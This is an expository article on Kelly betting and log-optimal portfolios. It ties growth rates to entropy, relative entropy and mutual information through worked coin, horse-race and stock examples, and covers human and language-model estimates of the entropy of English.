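# Kelly and log-optimal portfolios: information theory and long-run growth

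## Repeated investment, growth rates and entropy

A log-optimal portfolio, also called a Kelly or growth-optimal portfolio, divides an investor's money to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth after the next period. If an investor reinvests everything each period, their wealth cannot grow faster in the long run than it would with this portfolio. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, found the first version of this result in 1956, for bets. The probabilist Leo Breiman and the information theorist Thomas Cover later extended it to markets with many assets. The maximum growth rate is a quantity from information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure how much a receiver learns from a message.

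### Wealth as a product

An asset's gross return is what one unit of money invested in it becomes after one period. Henry Latané (1957), in *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management*, gives the example of a holding that costs $1,000, pays $40 in dividends and interest, and then sells for $1,060, for a gross return of 1.10. A gross return of 1 means no change, and 0 means total loss.

A portfolio b is a list of fractions b₁, …, bₘ that add up to 1, one for each asset. If the assets have gross returns X₁, …, Xₘ, the gross return of the portfolio is the weighted average

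R = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₘXₘ.

As prices move, the fraction of wealth held in each asset changes. If an investor puts $50 into a share and keeps $50 in cash, and the share then doubles in price, the investor has $100 in the share and $50 in cash, so the share is now two-thirds of the portfolio. Rebalancing means trading back to the intended fractions, here by selling $25 of the share. An investor who does this at the start of every period holds a constant rebalanced portfolio.

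Starting wealth W₀ then becomes, after n periods with portfolio returns R₁, …, Rₙ,

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Averages of products are awkward, but the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums are what the law of large numbers describes. If the returns are independent and share one distribution, and the expected logarithm is finite, then with probability one

(1/n) log₂(Wₙ/W₀) = (1/n)(log₂R₁ + … + log₂Rₙ) → E[log₂R].

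The limit is the growth rate, G. With logarithms to base 2, G is measured in bits, and a growth rate of one bit per period means wealth doubles each period. Dice and coins meet the two conditions exactly, but share prices do so only roughly.

For a bet with a few possible outcomes, *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) writes final wealth as a product over outcomes, with each outcome's factor raised to the number of times it came up. When the number of bets n is large, each count settles near n times the outcome's probability, which determines the growth rate.

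The average log growth per period converges to G with probability one, but wealth after n periods can still differ by a large factor from what steady growth at rate G would give. *Optimal Betting* (2025) adds a correction from the central limit theorem, which shows that the logarithm of wealth typically deviates from nG by an amount that grows like the square root of n.

### A coin with a 60% chance of winning

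Suppose a player can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A dollar on heads becomes two dollars or nothing. If the player stakes a fraction f of current wealth on heads, wealth changes by a factor 1 + f on heads and 1 − f on tails. (This is a constant rebalanced portfolio in which the two assets are cash and a betting ticket.)

The expected factor per toss is 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f. This rises with f, so staking everything (f = 1) maximises expected wealth, which then grows by a factor of 1.2 per toss. After ten tosses the expected fortune is 6.2 times the starting one. But the player has any money left only if all ten tosses come up heads, which has a probability of about 0.6%. In that case the fortune is 1,024 times the starting one, and this outcome accounts for the entire average. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, remarked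 that a player who keeps staking everything indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

The growth rate ranks the stakes differently. It is

G(f) = 0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f),

and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. In general, at even odds, the best stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. At a 20% stake the growth rate is 0.029 bits per toss, or about 2.03% compounded.

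| Share staked on heads | Expected factor per toss | Growth rate, bits per toss | Median wealth after 300 tosses, from $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | $25 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.0217 | about $2,280 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.0290 | $10,504 |
| 30% | 1.06 | 0.0213 | about $2,090 |
| 40% | 1.08 | −0.0035 | about $12 |
| 50% | 1.10 | −0.0490 | less than a cent |
| 100% | 1.20 | minus infinity | $0 |

The growth rate rises from zero as the stake increases, peaks at a stake of around 20%, returns to zero at about 39%, and then falls without limit. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so betting half the best stake still gives three-quarters of the best growth rate. A player who stakes more than 39% loses money in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. At a 40% stake, expected wealth after 300 tosses is about $266 billion, but median wealth is $12.

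The gap between expected and typical wealth remains at the best stake, although it is less extreme there. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey (2016) calculated that the 300-toss game, starting from $25 with a 20% stake, has a mean outcome of $3,220,637 and a median of $10,504. By the binomial distribution, only about 4% of players would reach the mean, and about as many would finish with less than $25.

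Haghani and Dewey also gave 61 finance and economics students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The coin's 60% bias towards heads was stated in bold, and the payout was capped at $250. In simulations, a player who always staked the same fraction of their money, anywhere from 10% to 20%, had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Of the 61 participants, 21% reached it and 28% went bust. Eighteen bet everything on a single toss. Participants learned of the cap only when they came near it. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the cap means 20% was not strictly the best stake in this game, but the cap can hardly explain why 41 of the 61 bet on tails at some point.

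Expected profit per dollar does not determine the best stake either. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn compares the coin with a loaded die that shows a six one time in five, where a bet on six pays five to one. Both bets earn 20 cents per dollar staked on average. The best stake on the die is only 4% of wealth and gives a growth rate of just under 0.0055 bits, less than a fifth of the coin's.

### Where the logarithm came from

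The logarithm entered the subject as a claim about how people value money. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), assumed that the satisfaction from a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes satisfaction a logarithmic function of wealth. This assumption gives a finite value to the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until the first heads. The game's expected payout is infinite, yet no reasonable person would pay twenty ducats to play. Bernoulli also concluded from the assumption that a man who risks his entire fortune behaves like a simpleton, whatever the prize. But a claim about satisfaction need not lead to a logarithm. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had used a square root to address the same game in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quoted, aware of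 the difference.

In a 1959 journal article, Latané argued from the probability of finishing ahead. In one of his examples, a gambler must bet everything at each toss of a fair coin on either blue tickets, which return 2.25 times the stake on heads and 0.50 on tails, or green tickets, which return 1.75 or 0.75. Blue has the higher expected return, 1.37 against 1.25, but green has the higher geometric mean, 1.145 against 1.06. The growth rate is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Over 100 tosses, blue finishes ahead only if at least 62 come up heads, which has a probability of about 1%.

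Kelly wrote that the gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his capital because the logarithm "is additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers applies to it. This reasoning assumes nothing about how the gambler values money. It does require him to reinvest his winnings, as Kelly showed with a counterexample in which a man's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His winnings add up rather than compound, so he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payout. With probability one, he will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

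### Entropy, relative entropy and mutual information

The coin's best growth rate can be rewritten. Putting f = 0.2 into the formula gives

G = 1 + 0.6 log₂0.6 + 0.4 log₂0.4 = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029.

The 0.971 is the entropy of the coin. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and the 60/40 coin has 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971. In *Elements of Information Theory*, Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas (1991) illustrate the unit with four outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Asking about the most likely outcome first identifies the result in an average of 1.75 yes-or-no questions, which equals the entropy and is the lowest average any scheme can achieve. A single toss of the 60/40 coin still takes one whole question, but a good code can approach 0.971 bits per toss by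 describing long runs of tosses together.

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) analyzes long sequences much as one analyzes reinvested wealth. The probability of a particular sequence of n tosses is a product of single-toss probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the average per toss approaches −H, where H is the entropy of a single toss. Nearly all the probability therefore falls on about 2 to the power nH sequences, and a code needs to number only those.

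Relative entropy compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is the expected logarithm of p/q when p is the truth. In coding terms it is the waste from believing q: a code built for q uses H(p) + D(p‖q) bits on average where the right code would use H(p). For the 60/40 coin against a fair one,

D = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

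This agrees with the coding account, since a code for a fair coin spends one bit per toss, and 1 = 0.971 + 0.029. Relative entropy behaves like a distance in some ways, but it is not symmetric. Cover and Thomas compute 0.2075 bits from a fair coin to a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads, and 0.1887 bits in the other direction. If q gives probability zero to something that can happen under p, D is infinite. (Readers who go back to Shannon's paper will find the words "relative entropy" there in another sense, for the ratio of a source's entropy to its possible maximum.)

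Relative entropy is never negative, and the proof takes one line once Jensen's inequality is in hand. The logarithm curves downward, so the average of the logarithms of some numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. Apply this to the ratios qᵢ/pᵢ, averaging with weights pᵢ over the outcomes that have pᵢ > 0:

−D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ log₂ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ) = log₂ Σ qᵢ ≤ log₂ 1 = 0.

Because the logarithm is strictly concave, equality requires all the ratios to be the same. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this happens only when p and q are equal. The same inequality explains the gap between expected and typical wealth. At a 20% stake, the logarithm of the coin bet's expected growth factor is log₂1.04 = 0.057 bits, while the expected logarithm is about half that.

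Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the second is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here X and Y stand for any two uncertain quantities. Suppose a tipster predicts a fair coin toss correctly 60% of the time, whichever side lands up. Before the tip, the entropy of the toss is 1 bit. After it, the named side has a 60% chance and the entropy is 0.971 bits, so the tip provides 0.029 bits of information. A tipster who is right 90% of the time provides 0.531 bits. Mutual information is a relative entropy between the joint probabilities of the two variables and the probabilities they would have if independent. It is therefore never negative either, and it is zero only when the tip and the toss are independent.

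The coin's best growth rate, its relative entropy from a fair coin, and the information in a tip that is right 60% of the time are all 0.029 bits. Kelly's theorem explains why they are equal for bets at fair odds. It also raises the more general question of how fast reinvested wealth can grow when many assets pay out at once and their prices already reflect someone's probability estimates.

A high growth rate does not guarantee that an investor will beat a given benchmark by a fixed date. In the coin game, a player who stakes 20% outgrows cash in the long run with probability one, but still has about a 4% chance of being behind it after 300 tosses. No other way of staking removes that risk without also removing all chance of gain. Some models of the stock market do allow a strategy, called relative arbitrage, that is certain not to trail the market at a date fixed in advance and has a positive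 chance of beating it.

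## Betting on a single winner: Kelly's result

Kelly's 1956 paper addressed a problem in communication theory. Shannon had defined a noisy channel's transmission rate as the mutual information between its input and output symbols. This rate had a practical meaning because his coding theorem showed that, with a suitable code, a sender can transmit binary digits at that rate with as few errors as desired. But many systems have no code. Engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise the transmission rate, even though nobody encodes a radar echo. Kelly considered this unjustified until someone could show what the rate was worth without coding.

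One option was to assign a cost to each kind of error and compare systems by average cost. Kelly rejected it because the costs would depend on factors outside the channel, so their average would generally be unrelated to Shannon's rate. He looked instead for a situation where a receiver profits from the information the channel delivers, and chose a gambler with a private wire.

The wire carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams, and the gambler receives them while he can still bet at even money. If the wire is error-free, he bets all his money on each game and doubles it every time. Kelly noted that with one game a week, this investment pays 100% a week, compounded weekly. The growth rate is one bit per game, which equals the rate at which the wire delivers information.

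If the wire is right only 60% of the time, the gambler's best stake and growth rate are the same as for the 60/40 coin. If it is right 90% of the time, he should stake 80% of his wealth on the team it names, and his wealth grows at 0.531 bits per game. In both cases the growth rate equals the wire's transmission rate, although nobody has encoded anything. Kelly then showed that this equality does not require two equally likely outcomes.

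### Proportional betting

Suppose that exactly one of m horses wins a race, and that horse i wins with probability pᵢ. A bet at oᵢ-for-1 returns oᵢ dollars for each dollar staked if the horse wins, and nothing otherwise. (The stake is part of the payout, so 3-for-1 is the same bet as 2-to-1.)

At many racetracks, the bets determine the odds. The track pools all the money and shares it among those who backed the winner. If a fraction rᵢ of the pool is on horse i and the track keeps nothing, each dollar on that horse pays 1/rᵢ dollars if it wins. The reciprocals of the odds then add up to 1, so r is a probability distribution, which can be read as the public's estimate of each horse's chances.

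The gambler divides all his wealth among the horses in fractions bᵢ. If horse i wins, his gross return is bᵢ/rᵢ, so his growth rate is

G = Σ pᵢ log₂(bᵢ/rᵢ).

Writing bᵢ/rᵢ as (pᵢ/rᵢ) ÷ (pᵢ/bᵢ) splits the logarithm in two:

G = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/rᵢ) − Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/bᵢ) = D(p‖r) − D(p‖b).

The gambler controls only the second term, which reaches its minimum of zero when b = p. Under this strategy, called proportional betting, he puts a tenth of his money on a horse that wins a tenth of the time, and his growth rate is D(p‖r).

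Betting everything on every race need not mean risking everything, because bets in the proportions r return exactly the amount staked whichever horse wins. Such bets can stand in for cash. For example, if a coin has a 60% chance of heads and each side pays 2-for-1, proportional betting puts 60% of wealth on heads and 40% on tails. The 40% on tails and an equal amount on heads together return 80% of wealth in either case, which leaves a net bet of 20% on heads.

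### Three horses, and why the gambler ignores the odds

Take three horses that win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and suppose a bookmaker offers 3-for-1 on each. These odds would be fair if all three were equally likely to win. The entropy of the race is 1.5 bits, and proportional betting earns

D(p‖r) = log₂3 − 1.5 = 0.085 bits per race.

At that rate, wealth grows by a factor of about 360 in 100 races. Another gambler wrongly believes that the second horse is the favourite and bets (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The relative entropy from p to these bets is 0.25 bits, so his growth rate is 0.085 − 0.25 = −0.165 bits, and after 100 races he has about 1/90,000 of his money left. Betting everything on the first horse in every race has the highest expected return, $1.50 per dollar, but leads to ruin with probability one, which *Elements of Information Theory* asks readers to prove as an exercise.

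If the odds change to 4-for-1, 4-for-1 and 2-for-1 but each horse's chance of winning stays the same, the third horse becomes a bad bet, with an expected return of 50 cents per dollar. The growth rates, in bits per race, are as follows.

| Bets on horses 1, 2 and 3 | Odds of 3, 3 and 3 | Odds of 4, 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.085 | 0.250 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.165 | 0 |
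| 1, 0, 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The new odds add 0.165 bits to every finite entry, so they cannot change which bets are best. Kelly wrote that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" The logarithm turns the product of bet and odds into a sum, so the odds contribute Σ pᵢ log₂oᵢ to the growth rate however the gambler divides his money.

The gambler puts a quarter of his wealth on a horse that returns, on average, only half of what is staked on it, because part of his bets cancel out. At odds of 4, 4 and 2, staking 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4 of his wealth on the three horses returns exactly the half he staked, whichever horse wins. The proportional bets (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) are therefore equivalent to keeping half his wealth in cash, putting 3/8 on the first horse and 1/8 on the second, and leaving the third alone. This net position depends on the odds, but proportional betting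 adjusts it without his having to look at them. He does need the right probabilities, and if he can learn something about the horses from the odds, he should use it.

When the odds match the true probabilities, D(p‖r) is zero and the best growth rate is zero. Kelly concluded that any departure from fair odds helps the gambler, whichever horse it favours. He also expected such departures to shrink, because bettors who notice that a horse's payout is too high will bet on it and lower the payout. He thought the same feedback probably operated in stock market speculation.

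The identity also implies that a gambler's wealth grows only if his bets are closer to the true probabilities p than the odds are, as measured by relative entropy from p. Stiffelman (2026) notes in *Investing is Compression* that two strategies facing the same odds differ in growth only through their divergence from p, so their results can be compared without knowing p. If one gambler finishes 100 races with eight times the wealth of another who started with the same amount, his probabilities fitted those results better by 0.03 bits per race, though a hundred races may be too few to tell skill from luck.

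### What a tip is worth

Suppose the gambler receives a signal Y before each race. After seeing it he should bet in proportion to the probabilities given the signal, by the same argument as before. His best growth rate without the signal is

Σ pᵢ log₂oᵢ − H(X),

where X is the winning horse. With the signal, the remaining uncertainty takes the place of the original entropy:

Σ pᵢ log₂oᵢ − H(X|Y).

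The difference between the growth rates with and without the wire is H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the mutual information I(X;Y). The odds cancel, so the wire adds the same amount to growth at generous odds as at fair ones. At fair odds, the gambler could make nothing without the wire, so his whole growth rate equals the transmission rate.

In the three-horse race at 3-for-1, suppose an informant reports truthfully whether the favourite will win. The favourite wins half the time, so the report carries one bit of information. If the answer is yes, the gambler puts everything on the favourite and triples his money. If it is no, he divides his money equally between the other two and gets back 1.5 times his wealth. His growth rate is ½ log₂3 + ½ log₂1.5 = 1.085 bits, one bit above the 0.085 he could achieve without the report. An informant who is right 90% of the time would raise the growth rate from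 0.085 to 0.616 bits, a gain of 0.531.

In markets where several assets can pay at once, the mutual information is only an upper limit on the gain in growth rate. Even in a race, the gambler may not receive the whole signal. Erkip and Cover (1998), in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, studied an investor who receives only a rate-limited description of the signal. By Kelly's result, the gain in a race equals the information the description carries about the winner, so a one-bit description can add at most one bit of growth.

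Past results can also serve as a signal. *Elements of Information Theory* gives the example of a shuffled deck with 26 red and 26 black cards, where a gambler bets at 2-for-1 on the colour of each card before it is dealt. On the first card he bets half his money on each colour, which gains nothing. If that card is black, 26 of the remaining 51 cards are red, so he bets 26/51 of his money on red and the rest on black. He keeps dividing his money in proportion to the red and black cards that remain. By the end of the deck his money has multiplied by 9.08, whatever the order of the cards.

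There are about 496 trillion possible orders of red and black. Betting card by card in proportion has the same effect as splitting the money equally among those orders at the start and betting each whole share on its own order through all 52 cards. Exactly one share survives, and it doubles 52 times. The final wealth is therefore always 2 to the power 52 divided by the number of orders, or about 9.08 times the starting money.

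### When the track takes a cut

Real racetracks keep part of the pool. The reciprocals of the odds then add up to more than 1, and cancelling bets lose money, so the gambler needs actual cash. If he keeps a fraction c and bets bᵢ on horse i, his growth rate is

G = Σ pᵢ log₂(c + oᵢbᵢ).

At the best division, moving a little money from cash to a horse he has backed must make no difference to growth. Working through that condition, Kelly found that wealth after a backed horse wins is pᵢoᵢ times what it was before. It follows that the bet on each backed horse is

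bᵢ = pᵢ − c/oᵢ.

Cash and bets must add up to 1, which gives

c = (1 − sum of pᵢ over the backed horses) / (1 − sum of 1/oᵢ over the backed horses).

The gambler must still decide which horses to back. Kelly's procedure ranks them by pᵢoᵢ, the expected return on a dollar. The gambler calculates the ratio for c with no horses, which gives 1, then recalculates it as he adds horses one at a time in order of rank. The smallest positive value is c, the fraction to keep in cash. He then bets pᵢ − c/oᵢ on each horse where this amount is positive.

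Suppose the three horses still have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the track pays 3-for-1, 3.6-for-1 and 2-for-1 after keeping 10% of the pool.

| Horse | Expected return per dollar | Ratio once the horse is included | Share of wealth bet | Gross return if the horse wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.750 | 28.6% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.643 | 7.1% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | not positive | 0 | 0.643 |

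The gambler keeps 64.3% in cash. He also bets on the second horse, although a dollar on it loses ten cents on average. If he backed only the first horse, his best stake would be 25% and his growth rate 0.085 bits. With both bets, his growth rate is 0.095 bits. The second bet pays in a race that the first one loses, when the gambler is poorer and an extra dollar adds more to the logarithm of his wealth. This insurance lets him raise his stake on the first horse. A horse is worth backing whenever its expected return exceeds c, which can be well below 1. Kelly pointed out that this breaks the rule of the "classical gambler", who never takes a bet with a negative expected gain. But if no horse has an expected return above 1, the gambler bets nothing, because he has no favorable bet to insure.

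The track's cut also means that the growth a tip adds need not equal the information it carries. Suppose a track pays 1.8-for-1 on a fair coin and a tipster is right 55% of the time. The tip carries 0.007 bits, but a dollar bet on it returns 99 cents on average, so the gambler ignores it and gains nothing. Kelly acknowledged that his formulas for tracks that take a cut have a less direct meaning in information theory.

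If the reciprocals of the odds add up to less than 1, the gambler can bet a fraction 1/oᵢ of his wealth on each horse i. The winning bet then pays back his original wealth, and the money he did not bet is a sure profit. *Elements of Information Theory* remarks that such odds are rare. Even at these odds, proportional betting maximises growth, rather than the riskless bets.

Costs charged on each trade change Kelly's formula less. Iyengar and Cover (2000), in *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs*, considered a market in which one asset pays off each period, all the others become worthless, and the investor pays a percentage to move money out of the winner. The best policy is to place the same orders that would be optimal without costs and accept whatever they yield. With three equally likely assets that pay 6-for-1, growth without costs is one bit per period. A 20% charge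 on every purchase and sale reduces it to 0.61 bits. The entropy of the race enters the growth rate as it does without costs, and the costs subtract a separate term.

### Gambling as data compression

When each of m horses pays m-for-1, the best growth rate is log₂m − H(p), so growth and entropy always add up to log₂m. In the three-horse example, they are 0.085 and 1.5 bits, which add up to log₂3, or about 1.585. For a bettor who knows the probabilities, each one-bit drop in entropy raises the best growth rate by one bit.

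The same trade-off holds for a single sequence of results, even when the gambler's probabilities are wrong. Suppose he bets on each symbol of a text in turn, at m-for-1. His final wealth, from a dollar, is mⁿ times the fraction of the dollar that has in effect ridden on that exact text. *Elements of Information Theory* turns these fractions into a code. Imagine a line of length 1, divided among all possible texts of n symbols in alphabetical order, where each text gets a segment as long as the fraction of money bet on it. To send a text, the sender writes a binary number that falls within its segment. A long segment is easy to hit, so a text on which the gambler wins a lot needs few digits: about

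n log₂m − log₂(final wealth).

The receiver needs an identical twin of the gambler, who makes the same bets, reconstructs the segments and reads off the text. Every doubling of the gambler's money saves one bit. Recording the colours in the deck of cards takes 52 bits at one bit per card. The gambler's factor of 9.08 saves 3.18 bits, so 49 bits are enough to number all the possible orders of the colours.

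Thomas Cover and R. C. King used this relation in 1978 to measure the entropy of English. Shannon had earlier asked a reader to guess the next letter of a passage until she got it right, and counted her guesses. His only subject was his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Guess counts show how a reader ranks the letters but not how confident she was, while bets record both.

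Cover and King's subjects saw the text so far and divided their capital among 27 possibilities for the next character, the 26 letters and a space. Bets on the correct character paid 27-for-1. The entropy estimate is log₂27, or 4.75 bits, minus the growth rate of the subject's capital. A subject who spreads the money evenly breaks even and gets an estimate of 4.75 bits. Any mismatch between the bets and the true probabilities lowers the winnings and raises the estimate, so in the long run the method gives an upper bound on the entropy. Debowski (2018) states a theorem that this bound holds with probability one for a source with stable statistics, but English is probably not such a source, according to *Elements of Information Theory*. On a short passage, a lucky subject can also produce an estimate below the true entropy.

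In the first experiment, 12 subjects bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone that Shannon had also used. Their individual estimates ran from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. The figure usually quoted, 1.34, comes from the average of their final fortunes, which a gambler could have obtained by dividing a dollar equally among the 12 at the start. Nearly all of that average comes from the best subject, since a twelfth of that subject's fortune alone gives 1.34. Combining the subjects' bets letter by letter gives a better estimate of 1.25 bits, which Debowski reports as the result of gambling by committee. In the second experiment, two subjects bet on 220 characters from a book on psychology, with estimates of 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

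These samples are small, and the method is hard to repeat. When Ren and colleagues tried it with volunteers recruited online, most gave up because they had to set odds on all 27 characters every time. The researchers went back to Shannon's guessing game and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people. They estimated 1.22 bits from the 1,000 best sessions, after extrapolating to longer contexts, and about 1.41 from all sessions. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* also objects that people bet too much on unlikely letters, which adds to the D(p‖b) term and inflates the estimate.

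A language model in effect places a full set of bets by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it does not tire as human bettors do. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how many bits per character four such models needed to encode web pages. The number was still falling when the models had about 10,000 characters of preceding text, although for poetry it seemed to level off much earlier. So 1.34 bits is a reasonable measure of how well good human bettors predicted one short passage, but it is probably well above the entropy of English as Shannon defined it, which is the limit as the context grows. Neither Scheibner and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues rule out that this limit is zero.

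### Rivals who change their bets

Kelly proved that a gambler who maximises the growth rate will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any rival who divides his money differently, and stay ahead. The proof covers only rivals who respond to a given signal with the same fractions every time, so it excludes a rival who doubles his stake after a loss or bets more cautiously once he is in front. Kelly acknowledged that theorems "remain to be proved" about strategies that vary. He also assumed that successive races are independent, and that successive errors on the wire are too. Breiman, and later Cover and his co-authors, extended the result to rivals whose bets may depend in any way on the whole past.

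## The log-optimal portfolio when several assets pay

Kelly's gambler can ignore the odds when choosing his bets because only one horse pays, so the logarithm of his return splits into a term for his bet and a term for the odds. In a stock market, most shares are still worth something at the end of the period, so the gross return is a sum, b·X = b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, whose logarithm does not split this way. The investor can no longer find the best fractions from the probabilities alone, and usually no formula gives them, but there is a simple test of whether a given portfolio is the best one.

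### Expected log return

The investor wants to maximise

w(b) = E[log(b·X)]

over all lists of fractions b that add up to 1. None of the fractions may be negative, which rules out borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares).

The function w is concave. If an investor puts half their money in one portfolio and half in another, their gross return is always the average of the two portfolios' gross returns. By Jensen's inequality, the mixture's expected log return is at least the average of theirs. The same holds for any other mixture, with a weighted average. So if no small change to a portfolio increases w, no large change does either.

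The optimal return is unique even when the fractions are not, as Algoet and Cover (1988) point out in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*. If two optimal portfolios had different returns with positive probability, a mix of them would have a higher expected log return than either. The fractions can differ only if some assets duplicate others, as when an investor can buy two shares separately or through a fund that holds half of each.

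A log-optimal portfolio with a finite growth rate exists if and only if the expected absolute value of log(X₁ + … + Xₘ) is finite, where X₁, …, Xₘ are the assets' returns, according to *Existence, Uniqueness and Evaluation of Log-Optimal Investment Portfolio* (Vajda and Osterreicher, 1993). The condition fails if all the assets might become worthless in the same period, because every portfolio then has an expected log return of minus infinity. It also fails if an asset's possible payouts are so large that its expected log return is infinite. The condition can still hold when individual assets might become worthless. In a horse race, for example, a bet on any single horse has an expected log return of minus infinity, but the condition holds because the sum of the returns is the winner's payout.

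### The Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Let b* be a log-optimal portfolio and R* = b*·X its gross return. Suppose the investor moves a small fraction λ of their wealth out of b* and into asset i. The gross return becomes

(1 − λ)R* + λXᵢ = R* × [1 + λ(Xᵢ/R* − 1)].

For small λ, the natural logarithm of the bracket is about λ(Xᵢ/R* − 1). The move therefore changes the expected log return by about λ(E[Xᵢ/R*] − 1). Since b* is optimal, this cannot be positive, so

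E[Xᵢ/R*] ≤ 1 for every asset i.

For every asset the investor holds, the expectation is exactly 1. The average of the expectations, weighted by the fractions b*ᵢ, is E[R*/R*] = 1. Since no expectation exceeds 1, every one with a positive weight must equal 1. The upper bound for all assets and the equality for those held are the Kuhn–Tucker conditions for this constrained maximisation.

Any other portfolio b, with gross return R = b·X, is a weighted average of the assets. Its expected return relative to R* is therefore

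E[R/R*] = Σ bᵢ E[Xᵢ/R*] ≤ Σ bᵢ = 1.

If an investor measures wealth in units of log-optimal wealth, no portfolio has an expected gross return above 1. This is called the numéraire property, after the term for the unit in which prices are stated.

The converse also holds. If E[R/R*] is at most 1 for every portfolio, Jensen's inequality gives E[log(R/R*)] ≤ log E[R/R*] ≤ 0, so no portfolio has a higher expected log return than b*. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, proved that the two properties are equivalent for any set of strategies that investors can mix. The set may be restricted, for instance by capping each asset at a tenth of the portfolio. It may also consist of strategies that run for many periods and react to past returns. An investor can mix two of these by dividing the money between them at the start, running both, and adding up the results. The long-run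 guarantees of log-optimal investing depend on this many-period version.

### Cash and a stock that doubles or halves

Suppose an investor can hold cash, which always returns 1, and a stock that doubles or halves each period with equal probability. The long-run growth rate is log₂1 = 0 for cash and ½ log₂2 + ½ log₂½ = 0 for the stock.

With a fraction b in the stock, the gross return is 1 + b after a rise and 1 − b/2 after a fall, so

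w(b) = ½ log₂(1 + b) + ½ log₂(1 − b/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + b) = 1/(2 − b), so b = ½. The growth rate is ½ log₂(1.5 × 0.75) = ½ log₂(9/8) = 0.085 bits, or about 6.1% per period.

The growth comes from rebalancing. An investor who starts with $50 in each asset and rebalances after the stock doubles has $75 in each. If the stock then halves, they have $112.50, even though the stock's price is back where it started. Without rebalancing, they would have their original $100. Cover's 2008 lecture *The natural mathematics arising in information theory and investment* used this example with the caption "Live off fluctuations".

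The Kuhn–Tucker conditions are easy to check by hand, because R* is either 1.5 or 0.75:

- Cash: ½(1/1.5) + ½(1/0.75) = ⅓ + ⅔ = 1.
- Stock: ½(2/1.5) + ½(0.5/0.75) = ⅔ + ⅓ = 1.

For other portfolios, the same calculation shows which asset the investor should buy more of.

| Share in stock | Expected gross return | Growth rate, bits | E[cash/R] | E[stock/R] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
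| 25% | 1.0625 | 0.065 | 0.971 | 1.086 |
| 50% | 1.1250 | 0.085 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 1.1875 | 0.065 | 1.086 | 0.971 |
| 100% | 1.2500 | 0 | 1.250 | 1.000 |

The stock has a higher expected return than the log-optimal portfolio, 1.25 against 1.125, yet its expected return relative to that portfolio is only 1. The stock does best when the portfolio also does well, so dividing by R* discounts those gains. The expected return of the stock measured in cash is 1.25, and so is that of cash measured in stock (first and last rows). Expected ratios therefore cannot rank the stock against cash, but Bell and Cover note that they do identify a best portfolio overall, the log-optimal one.

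If the stock doubles with probability p instead of ½, the best share to hold in it is 3p − 1 for p between ⅓ and ⅔. At p = ⅓ or less, the investor holds only cash. At p = ⅔ or more, the investor holds only the stock, and the condition for cash becomes an inequality, E[cash/R*] ≤ 1. At p = 0.8, for example, E[cash/R*] is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

This market is equivalent to a horse race. A dollar of stock has the same returns as half a dollar of cash plus half a dollar bet at 3-for-1 on a rise. Holding half of one's wealth in stock is therefore the same as betting a quarter of it at 3-for-1 with an even chance of winning, which is Kelly's best stake. This equivalence holds because there are two assets and two outcomes. With more outcomes than assets, the investor cannot in general build a separate bet on each outcome, so Kelly's formula no longer applies.

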